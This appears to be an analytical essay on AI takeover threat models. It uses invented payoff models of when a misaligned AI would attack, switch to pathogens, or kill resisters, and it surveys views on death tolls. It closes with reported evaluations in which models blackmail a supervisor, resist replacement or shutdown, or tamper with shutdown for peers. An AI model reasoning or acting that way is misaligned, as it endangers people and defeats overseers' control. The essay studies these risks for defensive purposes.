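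Suppose that a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI, a failed one is worth 0, and good behavior is worth 80 because people already let it run much of the economy. The AI would then attack only if its chance of success were above 80%, so hardening that cut the chance from 95% to 60% would deter it. An AI that expects people to retire it soon, and so gets only 10 from behaving, would attack in either case, although hardening would still make its attack less likely to succeed.

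This depends on a partial failure being costly. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, grants that such defences could prevent a quick, decisive strike, and says that what really happens will probably be messier than his scenario. He doesn't think they would stop the AI from winning the war that followed. France might protect its power grid from superintelligent hackers and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China. If the AI would win anyway, a botched first strike might leave it with 85 instead of 0. An attack with a 60% chance of working cleanly is then worth

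0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 85 = 94

and the AI attacks, even though good behavior is worth 80.

Kokotajlo also asks who would build the defences. Buterin thinks that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install some lamps and filters. In *AI 2027*, however, the best AIs are all misaligned, and people trust them. Kokotajlo expects these AIs to fund impressive-looking defensive projects while neglecting the ones that would stop a takeover. An honest rival six months behind might be too late to help.

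Tom Davidson replied in a comment that six months might not matter much when physical infrastructure takes years to install. He also suggested that developers could catch an AI that was holding back by asking human experts for the 50 most promising defences and checking whether the AI had left out any good ones. Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle anything, because people would disagree about whether an omission was sinister or a difference in judgement.

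Buterin acknowledges that his plan works only if local authorities that the AI doesn't control run physical security, the AI can't hack everyone's defences at once, and people want to defend themselves. All three conditions could fail if the most powerful AIs are secretly working together. But the objection about sabotage is much weaker against filters, stockpiles and hand-operated valves that people put in place before such AIs exist. The difficulty is getting anyone to pay for them. Buterin also admits that many of his measures are unrealistic on a short timeline.

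### How hard is it to kill everyone?

Some protection already exists because people live almost everywhere. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines how far this protection goes. Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed.

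| Route | What RAND found | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction, even with all 12,000-plus warheads | People are too dispersed, and the weapons would produce too little ash and fallout |
| Engineered pathogens | The team could not rule extinction out | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them |
| Extremely potent greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, though the AI's role was unclear | Someone would have to make a few hundred megatons without being stopped |

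A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Greenhouse gases are more worrying for the species' survival, because moving to the poles or a remote valley would not help if the whole planet became too hot.

According to the study, an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, gained control of the relevant physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and could keep running without human maintainers. Hardening can directly obstruct the AI's control of physical systems, and better surveillance can make its preparations harder to hide.

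The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes a warning that a pathogen would not need to be more than 99% lethal if the AI also fired nuclear weapons at the remaining population centres. It also quotes a warning that survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so even a group large enough to sustain itself might die out.

RAND's results are much more informative about extinction than about lethality, since the pathogen that leaves 800,000 survivors has killed more than 7.999 billion people. It is also much easier to take over the world than to kill everyone in it. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940. The Netherlands surrendered after the bombing killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of its population.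 The Observatory argues that an AI that had gained control could then kill people by any means and over any length of time. It doesn't mention that the Dutch example supports this too, since the occupiers murdered about 100,000 Dutch Jews after the surrender.

### How an AI might respond to a hardened target

An AI that finds a target too hard to attack might wait. The delay saves lives while it lasts, and it helps in the long run if human defences improve faster than the AI's means of attack. But the AI could use the time to build up secretly. In the comments on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the author accepted that the risk could become much worse if countries built more or different weapons and used them alongside other weapons of mass destruction. The world once had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons, during the Cold War. RAND's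 finding about today's arsenal might not hold for one that an AI had expanded.

Alternatively, the AI might attack before the hardening is finished. Suppose a takeover is worth 100 to it, failure is worth nothing and good behavior is worth 40. Its chance of success is 70% today but will fall to 30% once people finish a five-year hardening programme. Attacking today has an expected value of 70, compared with 30 after the programme, so the AI has a good reason to attack before the programme ends. People could reduce this danger by starting the programme while AIs are still too weak to win, or by installing the most effective measures quickly.

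The most serious possibility is that the AI switches to a deadlier method. In the next example, the same AI can choose between a cyberattack, which kills 50 million people, and a pathogen, which kills 4 billion. For simplicity, the example assumes that these people die whether or not the takeover succeeds. Without hardening, the cyberattack has an 80% chance of success and the pathogen 70%. Using the pathogen also lowers the AI's payoff by 10, because the AI loses useful workers. Hardening computers cuts the cyberattack's chance of success to 30%, and hardening against disease cuts the pathogen's to 20%.

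| What people harden | Value of a cyberattack | Value of a pathogen attack | What the AI does | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | **80** | 60 | Cyberattack | 50 million |
| Computers | 30 | **60** | Pathogen | 4 billion |
| Defences against disease | **80** | 10 | Cyberattack | 50 million |
| Both | 30 | 10 | Behaves, for 40 | none |

Hardening only the computers makes things 80 times worse here, because it blocks the less deadly attack and leaves the deadlier one open. Hardening only against disease doesn't change what this AI does, but it would save billions of lives if the AI preferred the pathogen. People should therefore block the deadliest methods first, or at least not leave them until last. If both methods became unattractive, a sufficiently capable AI might find a third, and nobody can be sure how deadly it would be.

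### Survivors who could rebuild

Shelters and remote settlements might not save people even if an AI left them alone. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on the educational site AISafety.info, suggests that an AI might not bother to pursue people in remote places as long as they didn't start rebuilding civilization. It adds that they might die anyway, because the AI's factories and power plants could gradually make the Earth uninhabitable.

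An AI would have more reason to hunt down a bunker with engineers, computers and a machine shop than a fishing village. Redwood Research notes that an AI without total dominance might kill most people after a takeover to improve its odds of staying in power. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post imagined an AI keeping a list of everyone who used air filters and killing them separately. He thought it could ignore anybody left underground, since they would reveal themselves as soon as they tried to do anything.

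This argument against shelters is weaker than it sounds. Someone who would have died without a shelter is no worse off if the AI pursues them into one. The shelter does harm only if it leads the AI to kill people it would otherwise have spared, for instance by releasing a pathogen that persists in the environment instead of bombing a few known sites. Hunting down 800,000 survivors would also add only about 0.01% to the death toll in RAND's example, though it would matter enormously for whether humanity continues.

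### Shelters and missile shields in the Cold War

American strategists long argued about whether protecting people from nuclear weapons made war more likely. Herman Kahn favoured civil defence. He drew up a table of "tragic but distinguishable" postwar states, ranging from 2 million to 160 million dead, and thought it was worth spending a lot of money to reduce the number of deaths. Fallout shelters were fairly cheap, since a thick layer of earth or concrete blocks most of the radiation. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, argued that they would save more lives per dollar than extra weapons would.

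Critics replied that shelters would do little for people close to an explosion and might look like preparation for a first strike. They might look that way because they lower the first-strike threshold from nuclear strategy, which is how large a prize must be to make attacking worthwhile. With an even chance of disarming the opponent, an attacker that would suffer damage of 100 from retaliation needs a prize worth more than 102. If shelters cut the damage to 40, it needs a prize worth more than 42. The opponent can make the same calculation and may build more weapons to restore the threat of retaliation.

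Some Americans did read Soviet shelters this way. In the 1970s the American official Paul Nitze took the Soviet civil defence programme as evidence that Soviet leaders hoped to survive and win a nuclear war. The CIA concluded in 1978 that the programme would not embolden them to risk one. Shelters can therefore cause alarm even when they don't make their owner more aggressive. Switzerland built enough shelter places for its entire population without alarming anyone, because it had no nuclear weapons to launch while its people sheltered.

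Missile defence had clearer effects on arsenals. After the Soviet Union began building interceptors around Moscow in the 1960s, the United States put several warheads on each of many missiles, partly to overwhelm such defences. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled in the 1970s. Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, an upgrade to help its submarine missiles get through to Moscow. McNamara warned in 1967 that a large American shield would provoke a similar Soviet build-up, and in 1972 the two superpowers agreed by treaty to limit their defences, but the extra warheads remained. The interceptors may well have put Moscow in more danger.

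Defenders of shelters can fairly say that this is evidence only against shields, because the United States never built enough shelters to show whether they would have had the same effect.

### Would an AI see shelters as a threat?

Soviet shelters worried Americans because American safety depended on being able to kill Soviet citizens in retaliation. An AI doesn't normally depend on being able to kill people, so it loses nothing it needs if they wear better masks, which don't help them bomb its data centres. It also can't openly order a thousand more missiles, as the Pentagon could. At least until it controls a good deal of industry, it must keep any build-up small enough to hide.

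There are two exceptions. First, an AI might protect itself by taking hostages, for instance by threatening to release a virus if anyone switched it off. Vaccines and filters would weaken this threat, and the AI might look for a worse virus, much as the United States added warheads. Second, backup systems make switching an AI off less harmful to people. Suppose people expect 30 units of harm from leaving a suspicious AI running and 50 from switching it off, because hospitals and power stations rely on it. They leave it running. If manual backups reduce the harm from switching it off to 20, they switch it off. An AI that understood this could reasonably regard even a hand-operated pump, which can't hurt it, as a step towards shutdown.

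*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's international security centre, warns that loose comparisons between AI and nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the arms race's worst dynamics. That is a good reason not to dismiss protection just because it is incomplete. A measure that cut deaths from 4 billion to 3 billion would be hugely valuable, even if it looked like a failure by the standards of *AI 2027*.

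### What is worth hardening on either view

The case is strongest for clean air, protective masks, pathogen surveillance and vaccines that people can make locally. These measures obstruct one of the deadliest known methods of attack, give people no new way to harm an AI, and save lives in natural epidemics too. They also help against AIs that have no heavier attack to turn to. Redwood Research points out that failed takeover attempts could kill many people, especially if there are many rogue AIs and one of them stands to gain from a pandemic. The measures could reduce those deaths even if they didn't prevent a takeover in the long run. Vermeer's proposal to restrict the most potent greenhouse gases has similar advantages, because it would remove a method of attack that no shelter could protect against.

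Stores of food, clean water and medicine are nearly as safe a choice. They make an AI shutdown slightly easier for people to cope with, but they mostly keep people alive during a disaster that has already begun. Backups that replace an AI's services have more mixed effects. They would save lives in a cyberattack, but they also make it easier to switch off an AI that is behaving well, so their effect on the chance of an attack depends on how likely the AI thinks it is to be switched off despite behaving well.

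The benefit of cyber defence depends even more on how the AI responds. Cyber defence could prevent a takeover altogether, which is a strong reason to have it, but it might save no lives if the AI then turned to a pathogen. It is much safer when combined with strong defences against disease. Bunkers equipped to rebuild civilization would barely change expected deaths, and their value for preventing extinction depends on whether the AI would find them. Interceptors and armed drones are the hardest to justify as pure protection, because people could use many of them to attack the AI's machines, and the AI would have to plan for that.

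## If an AI does attack, does stronger resistance mean more deaths?

If off-switches, threats and hardening all fail to deter an AI and it attacks, resistance can still save lives by making the attack fail. But it can also cause deaths, if the AI kills people it would have spared had they been helpless. Which effect is larger depends partly on how many people a successful takeover would kill, and why.

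### How many people would a takeover kill?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people now alive, and he puts the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 25%. Both figures assume that a takeover has happened. He describes his notes as low-effort work on a very speculative topic.

Many of these deaths would have little to do with resistance. An AI that had already won might expand its industry until people could no longer live on Earth, and Greenblatt expects this to kill about 30% of people on average. Resistance matters most for deaths from the takeover itself, when an AI kills people in order to win or to stay in power. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people, with a 5% chance of extinction. He thinks there is a 15% chance that expansion does cause extinction,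 so the takeover itself accounts for about

0.85 × 25% ≈ 21%

of humanity, or roughly 1.7 billion people.

That average covers a wide range, because Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill most people or almost nobody. He also thinks a weaker AI would probably kill more. Strengthening human resistance has much the same effect as weakening the AI, so his view seems to imply that stronger resistance makes a takeover deadlier.

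Even if stronger resistance makes successful takeovers deadlier, it may reduce the average number of deaths per attack, because the AI wins less often. Suppose a strong AI wins 95 out of 100 attacks and kills 10% of people when it wins. A weaker AI, which people can resist more effectively, wins only 10 out of 100 but kills 60% when it wins. If failed attacks kill nobody, the strong AI kills an average of 9.5% of people per attack and the weaker one kills 6%. Estimates of deaths given a takeover miss this difference because they exclude failed attacks.

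### Does killing more people help an AI win?

A commenter on the Redwood Research notes thought stronger resistance would usually mean more deaths, because an AI only slightly smarter than humanity as a whole would have to guard against people launching missiles, building a rival AI or sabotaging its machines. Once it had enough robots to do without human workers, it could release an engineered virus and no longer have to predict what people might do.

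Greenblatt replied that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that coup leaders often do best by avoiding bloodshed. In April 1974, for instance, Portuguese officers overthrew a four-decade-old dictatorship, and only a handful of people died. Other commenters objected that coup leaders want people to rule over, whereas an AI might not. Greenblatt answered that rulers who live off mineral wealth need very few of their citizens. A commenter replied that such rulers still avoid massacres because sanctions would stop them selling the minerals.

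The comparison still partly holds, because killing people turns bystanders into enemies, which is a problem for any attacker that could still lose. Greenblatt also notes that an AI might spare people to keep human allies for a while. An AI too strong for anyone to defeat would have neither reason for restraint, but it would also have little military reason to kill anyone.

In *AI 2027*, the AI kills almost everyone only after it has gained control. Greenblatt points out that these killings do almost nothing for its chances of taking over. Mass killing earlier would have provoked a stronger response, when the AI could instead keep quietly accumulating power. He also suggests that if killing 30% of people would already cripple armies and governments, killing 90% might add very little to an AI's chance of winning.

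Another commenter suggested that an AI might start a nuclear war between states, because nuclear weapons are deadlier to people than to AIs. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill fewer than a quarter of people, with fewer than a billion dying in the initial exchange. In such a war, weapons that people might have hoped to use against an AI would do much of the killing, and the AI would not need to build its own.

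### Clever antagonists and rounding errors

Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. This threat to the AI would remain even if people had lost and given up all their weapons, because it comes from what they know.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano says the danger depends on how powerful the AI is. Killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict. It might threaten mass killing to make people back down, then carry out the threat if they refused. It might also find it hard to be sure that living people were harmless. He thinks a very powerful AI would gain almost nothing by killing people. Even a moderately advanced civilization, he says, could use less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of people seriously inconveniencing it below one in a billion.

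Christiano seems to have the stronger argument when the AI has already won. People would need chips, electricity and a lot of time to build a rival superintelligence, and an AI that controlled the world's chip factories could deny them all three without killing them. One commenter argued that a superintelligence should worry more about the successors it builds itself, because people could not compete with it at building them. Another replied that it could have both problems at once. That is true, but stopping people from building a rival would be much easier than controlling its own successors.

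Soares's argument is stronger during the struggle, when people still have working data centres and the AI can't watch all of them. Time matters a great deal to the AI then, and it might not have enough to police people carefully. The two men also disagree about how long this period would last. Soares suspects that a single AI would gain a decisive advantage and make any fight over resources short. Christiano thinks that several powerful AIs might fight one another, and that this is the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. An AI that industrialised a few days faster than its rivals could gain a much larger share of the world, and might kill people in the process. Human resistance would make little difference to those deaths, since the AIs would be racing against each other.

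Christiano thinks a takeover is about as likely as not to involve billions of deaths. He separately guessed that there is a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most people die because of one, which again implies mass death in about half of takeovers. He warned readers to treat these numbers as having "0.5 significant figures".

### Could an AI kill only half of humanity?

The researcher John Clark Levin replied to Greenblatt in 2026 that a hostile superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. The first three of his estimates below are not conditional on a takeover.

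| Outcome | Levin's estimate |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny number of survivors in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| Superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people | 63% |
| **Average share of people killed, given a takeover** | **about 89%** |

Levin thinks people would resist desperately rather than let an AI's factories boil the oceans. In his view, either they would beat the AI before it gained a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. He sees few stable outcomes in which an AI kills billions of people and lets the rest live, because the survivors would have to be too weak to bother it.

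He also thinks defences tend to hold until they suddenly collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of room, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until the enemy defeats it. Suppose a disease kills 2% of patients who are treated in hospital and 40% of those who aren't, and a city has 1,000 hospital beds. If 1,000 people fall ill, 20 die. If 3,000 fall ill, 820 die, so tripling the number of patients multiplies the deaths by 41.

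Doubling the number of beds would reduce those 820 deaths to 440, and tripling it would reduce them to 60. The risk of hospitals collapsing is therefore a reason to build stronger defences, at least against a disease that doesn't adapt to them. An AI could adapt by infecting more people until the hospitals failed. The extra beds would then save lives only if the AI was unable or unwilling to infect that many.

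Levin's last comparison is with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces forces that kill some passengers and spare others. Similarly, he thinks only a narrow range of abilities and intentions would lead a superintelligence to kill about half of humanity.

An AI attack might differ considerably from country to country, unlike an airliner crash, which is much the same for everyone on board. A catastrophe can clearly kill a huge share of a population without killing everyone. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population, and the Nazis murdered about two-thirds of Europe's Jews.

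But these cases don't refute Levin, because the plague was not an attempt to kill everyone, and the Nazis stopped because foreign armies defeated them. If an AI had defeated every army in the world, nobody would be left to stop it. His view is most convincing for an AI that wants to exterminate people and has already beaten them, and less so for a war that people might win after losing a continent, or for an AI that stops once it has what it needs.

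### What if the AI can disarm people without killing them?

An AI might be able to win without much killing, a possibility left out of the choice Levin describes between early defeat and extermination. Such an AI might take over data centres, chip factories and military communications in one night, then guard them with robots. People would be just as angry as in Levin's scenario, but they would have no way to fight, so the AI wouldn't need to kill them.

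He does consider something close to this, saying that people could die passively, as a by-product of industry, only if the AI disempowered them almost instantly and its concern for them fell within a "Goldilocks" range. The AI would have to care enough to choose a gentler takeover, which would probably take more effort, but not enough to mind killing billions of people afterwards. This is a fair argument that a gentle takeover followed by mass death is unlikely. But an AI that cared enough to disarm people gently might well care enough to keep them alive, in which case a takeover could kill almost nobody.

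Levin's figure of 89% seems to leave no room for such takeovers. It is almost exactly what one gets by assuming that every takeover falls into his first two groups, that everyone dies in the first, and that half of people die in the second:

(29 + 0.5 × 8) / (29 + 8) = 33/37 ≈ 89%

If 10 of the 63 percentage points in his third group were takeovers that killed almost nobody, the average would fall to 33/47, or about 70%. If 29 were, it would fall to 50%, which is Greenblatt's figure. Much of the gap between the two estimates could therefore come from disagreement about how often an AI could take over while killing almost nobody, or from counting such cases differently.

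An AI would find it hard to disarm people without killing them. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thought that destroying human technology would be easier for an AI than killing everyone, since eight billion people without machines could not build a rival superintelligence. But the commenter added that most of those people depend on global supply chains to stay alive. An AI that wrecked the power grid would disarm people but also starve them. To spare them, it would have to take away the data centres and missiles while keeping water pumps, fertiliser plants and food deliveries going.

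Only a very capable AI could do that during a war, and people can make it harder. If they scatter their military computers among hospitals and waterworks, for example, an AI will find it difficult to disable the computers without damaging those services. Levin's argument therefore applies best to an AI that is powerful enough to beat people but not to control them. Greenblatt and Christiano also expect more killing in that case. Another of Levin's reasons to expect extermination, that a rogue AI might behave irrationally, does not depend on how well people can resist.

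### Three levels of resistance

A simple model, with values chosen for illustration, shows how deaths could first rise and then fall as resistance grows stronger. Gaining control of the world is worth 1 to an AI, a failed attack is worth 0, and not attacking is worth 0.4. The AI can make a limited attack, which spares most people, or a thorough one. A thorough attack lowers the AI's payoff by 0.1 whether or not it wins, perhaps because it loses useful workers.

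| Resistance | Chance a limited attack succeeds | Chance a thorough attack succeeds | Value of a limited attack | Value of a thorough attack | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 95% | 98% | **0.95** | 0.88 | Limited attack |
| Middling | 55% | 80% | 0.55 | **0.70** | Thorough attack |
| Strong | 10% | 35% | 0.10 | 0.25 | No attack, for 0.40 |

If human resistance is weak, a limited attack will almost certainly succeed, so the AI has no reason to launch a thorough one. If resistance is moderate, a limited attack might well fail, and the AI does better by killing the people who could stop it. If resistance is strong, neither kind of attack is worth the risk to the AI.

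To count the dead, suppose that a limited attack kills 50 million people whether or not it succeeds. A thorough attack kills 4 billion if it succeeds and 1 billion if it fails. With weak resistance, 50 million people die. With middling resistance, the expected number is

0.8 × 4 billion + 0.2 × 1 billion = 3.4 billion

which is 68 times as many, although the chance of a takeover has fallen only from 95% to 80%. With strong resistance, nobody dies.

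This last result depends on the AI having a tolerable alternative to attacking. If it expects that people will almost certainly delete it, not attacking might be worth only 0.2, the value of whatever it could finish before then. A thorough attack is worth 0.25 even against strong resistance, so the AI attacks. The expected number of deaths is about 2 billion, and the chance of a takeover is 35%. Both figures are lower than with middling resistance. Compared with weak resistance, strong resistance prevents most takeovers but leads to about 40 times as many expected deaths.

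In this model, resistance increases deaths only by changing the kind of attack the AI makes. If the AI would attack thoroughly however strongly people resisted, perhaps because its goal was to kill people, stronger resistance would reduce expected deaths, from 3.9 billion with weak resistance to 3.4 billion with middling resistance and 2 billion with strong resistance.

The AI switches to a thorough attack when killing more people raises its chance of winning by more than the penalty for doing so. Against weak resistance, a thorough attack adds only 3 percentage points (0.03) to its chance of success, which is less than the penalty of 0.1. Against middling resistance it adds 25 points (0.25), which is more. Greenblatt's question about what an AI gains from further deaths concerns this increase, and his point about human allies concerns the penalty. If the penalty were 0.3 because the AI's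 human helpers would desert, a thorough attack against middling resistance would be worth only 0.50 to the AI, compared with 0.55 for a limited attack. The AI would then choose the limited attack, and 50 million people would die instead of 3.4 billion.

Changing how resistance works could have the same effect. If people's defences cut a thorough attack's chance of success to 60% instead of 80%, that attack would be worth 0.50 to the AI, which would again prefer the limited attack. Resistance is most dangerous when an AI can remove it by killing the people who carry it out, for example if a few thousand soldiers and engineers had to defend every data centre in person.

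Bluffing is risky too. If people with weak defences convinced the AI that their defences were strong, they might prevent the attack. But if they convinced it only that their defences were middling, it would kill billions more people than it needed to. The model assumes the AI knows its chances exactly, which no real attacker does. A cautious AI that was unsure how hard people would fight might choose the thorough attack to be safe.

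The invented numbers show that Greenblatt's claim about weaker AIs is compatible with the view that strong resistance saves lives. That claim is about moving from weak to middling resistance, whereas strong resistance helps mostly by preventing attacks or making them fail. The numbers can't show how wide the dangerous middle range is, or whether human resistance falls within it.

### Could a war stay limited?

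An AI might start a war without intending to fight it to the end. Many human wars stay limited. China and the United States fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and neither tried to conquer the other's territory. Goldstein asks whether people and AIs could limit a war in the same way, and models the choice as a stag hunt (or assurance game), in which each side does best by cooperating if the other side cooperates too.

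| | The other side fights a limited war | The other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| **You fight a limited war** | 0.4 each | 0 for you, 0.3 for them |
| **You fight a total war** | 0.3 for you, 0 for them | 0.1 each |

With these payoffs, each side does better by holding back if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to fight a total war. The two sides therefore need a limit that each expects the other to respect.

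Schelling called such limits focal points. If several people each write down a positive number and win a prize only if they all choose the same one, they tend to choose 1 because it stands out. In war, a coastline, a national border or the difference between nuclear and ordinary explosives can stand out in the same way. A coastline is an obvious place for an army to stop, but if it stopped ten miles inland, its enemy might reasonably doubt that it would stay there.

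Schelling thought a limit works better when both sides can break it, because each can then retaliate by breaking it too. In 1962 Robert McNamara said the United States should aim at an enemy's military forces and not its civilians, and that this would give the enemy a strong incentive to spare American cities. Each side had a reason to spare the other's civilians because its own could be attacked in return.

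Goldstein argues that most of these limits would be missing from a war between people and AIs. An AI may have no cities or territory, and it may have no civilians, since any copy of it might join the fighting. Biological weapons could kill billions of people but can't infect a data centre, so an AI would lose a great deal by giving them up, while people would lose nothing by making the same promise. People would therefore have little to offer in return for an AI's restraint. Even tit for tat, the strategy of treating others as they have treated you, requires each side to be able to do something comparable to the other.

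Many data centres are in or near cities, so people might be unable to bomb the AI without killing their own civilians. Distance helps to keep countries at peace because an army usually gets weaker the farther it is from home, but it wouldn't help much against an AI, whose cyberattacks would work as well from another continent as from nearby. Goldstein warns that without shared limits such a war might move "inescapably towards total war".

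That seems too strong. Wars can stay limited even when the two sides are very unequal. The United States, for example, did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, which had none. The example is imperfect, because North Vietnam had a nuclear-armed ally in the Soviet Union, and an AI probably wouldn't have much sense of shame or any voters to answer to. But an AI could also hold back purely for its own convenience. An AI that needed the power grid would try not to destroy it, whatever people did.

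A total war might also kill fewer people than people might expect from the name. Goldstein defines it as a war in which each side tries to incapacitate the other completely, and an AI might do that by disarming people instead of killing them.

Goldstein suggests several ways to create the missing limits. One draws on the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 suggestion that countries publish "price lists" for acts of war. People could pair each city with a computer cluster and announce that they would destroy the cluster if the AI destroyed the city. A more ambitious idea is to give AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a war could be about its borders. Developers could also separate civilian AIs from military ones.

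A list of penalties for attacks would work only if the AI cared about losing the cluster, which it might not if it had copies elsewhere. If it did care, the list would at least make clear that people would answer a limited attack with a limited response. An AI that expected people to destroy all of its computers after any attack would have strong reason to make its first attack as damaging as possible. An AI state in Antarctica would give people a clear target and keep the fighting away from cities. It would also let the AI build power stations and weapons out of human reach, so a war might be less deadly, but people would be more likely to lose it.

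### Would surrender save lives?

If fighting back leads an AI to kill more people, people might live longer by surrendering, because an AI that gained control without a fight would not need a thorough attack. The Dutch surrender in 1940 spared other cities the bombing that Rotterdam had suffered, although it did nothing to protect the country's Jews.

The same invented numbers can show what the choice depends on. Let b be the chance that an AI in control of the world later kills everyone who is left, whether people surrendered or lost a war. Take the world population as 8 billion. If people surrender, the expected number of deaths in billions is 8b. If they fight a thorough attack with middling resistance, the AI wins 80% of the time, killing 4 billion people in the war and perhaps the other 4 billion later. When it loses, 1 billion die. The expected number is

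0.8 × (4 + 4b) + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 + 3.2b

Surrender means fewer deaths if b is below about 71%. If people can resist strongly and the AI attacks anyway, that threshold falls to about 31%, because people would have a much better chance of winning.

So the choice between fighting and surrendering depends heavily on what an AI is expected to do after winning. Greenblatt originally put the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%, and at that level surrender would save lives in both cases. Someone who thought that an AI in control would nearly always exterminate people should prefer to fight in both. Greenblatt has since raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from 25% to perhaps 35%. That weakens the case for surrender, particularly for people with a good chance of winning.

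This calculation includes only deaths, but surrender would also guarantee the takeover. Many people would think it worth risking a large number of lives to prevent that, as people have in earlier wars.

People would also have little reason to trust the AI's terms. They would have to hand over the weapons, data centres and off-switches that they might otherwise use to punish a broken promise, and the AI would be even stronger afterwards. Goldstein describes this commitment problem for bargains before a war, and it is worse for a surrender because one side gives up nearly everything at once. An AI might keep its word because it needed human workers or cared a little about people, but it would have those reasons to spare people even without a promise.

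The AI might not trust people either, since they would still know how to build another superintelligence and could break a promise not to. An AI that took this risk seriously would have to watch people after they surrendered, and might kill them anyway if it couldn't watch them well enough.

Humanity has no single government that could surrender for everyone, so some countries or armed groups would probably keep fighting after others had stopped. If the AI couldn't tell who had surrendered, it might attack everyone. A fast attack might also leave no time to negotiate, and an AI can't call back a virus that is already spreading.

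Finally, a reputation for surrendering could bring on the attack. In the model, strong resistance deters an AI that values good behavior at 0.4, because a limited attack has only a 10% chance of success. But suppose the AI thinks that people might give in as soon as the attack begins. If it puts the chance of this at 40%, a limited attack is worth

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46

and the AI attacks. The threshold is one in three. Surrender might save lives once a thorough attack is about to begin, but people who want to deter an attack have to convince the AI that they will fight.

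## How do current AI systems act when threatened?

No AI system has yet been in a position to seize power, so there is no direct evidence of whether people's ability to fight back would restrain one or provoke it. The closest evidence comes from tests in which researchers tell a language model that someone is about to switch it off or replace it, or have it play a national leader in a nuclear crisis.

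### Blackmail to stop a shutdown

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, drew attention with an experiment from its study *Agentic Misalignment*. As Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 could infer from a set of fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

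This looks like a small first strike. Claude expected to be shut down, had only a few hours to prevent it, and used information from the emails to blackmail its supervisor. But blackmail is a form of influence, which is one of the milder options on Clark's list of ways to deal with people who can override an AI, and it would have left the supervisor alive and in the job.

An inbox containing both an affair and a deadline also resembles the start of a thriller, and a model trained on many thrillers may just continue the story. To measure the effect of the threat alone, researchers have to vary the threat and keep everything else the same.

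### Judging one's own replacement

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in a scenario with no opportunity for blackmail. Each model was given test scores for an AI system already in use and for a proposed replacement, which scored about two percentage points higher on average. The model had to recommend keeping the old system or switching to the new one. It answered each question twice, once as the old system and once as the replacement.

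The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which the model voted to keep the old system when it was that system, and to replace the old system when it was the new one. A model that judged only by the scores would vote the same way in both roles.

| Model | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 77.7% |

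Thirteen of the 23 models scored above 40%. The rate tripled from GPT-5.1 to the next version, GPT-5.2. The lowest score came from a model made by Anthropic, whose AI had blackmailed its supervisor in the other test. The two tests are too different to show that Anthropic had fixed the problem, but they suggest that how a model responds to replacement depends heavily on how its developer trained it.

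Biased models tended to protect themselves when the replacement was only slightly better, by inventing costs of switching that they dismissed in the other role. When the gap was large, they usually accepted replacement. One model's rate of bias fell from 70% to 38% when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence against the view that better reasoning will make AIs more intent on preserving themselves. The rate also fell when the prompt described the successor as a continuation of the model, and rose when it described the successor as a competitor. The effect of describing the successor as a continuation is a point in favour of companies' promises to preserve retired models.

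However, a model that simply argued for whichever system it was playing would score close to 100% on this measure, even if self-preservation played no part in its answers. The replacement in these scenarios isn't facing shutdown. The test shows that many models give biased advice when they have a stake in the answer, which is much less extreme than an attack.

Other AIs may also defend a threatened AI. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes cases in which models protected other models from shutdown, for instance by inflating their scores or tampering with the shutdown mechanism, often without any explicit incentive. If more capable systems did this too, people who threatened one AI might provoke several.

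### Staying on, or finishing the job?

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies whether people can control advanced AI, tested resistance to shutdown more directly. According to Thorstad, they asked thirteen leading models to solve maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

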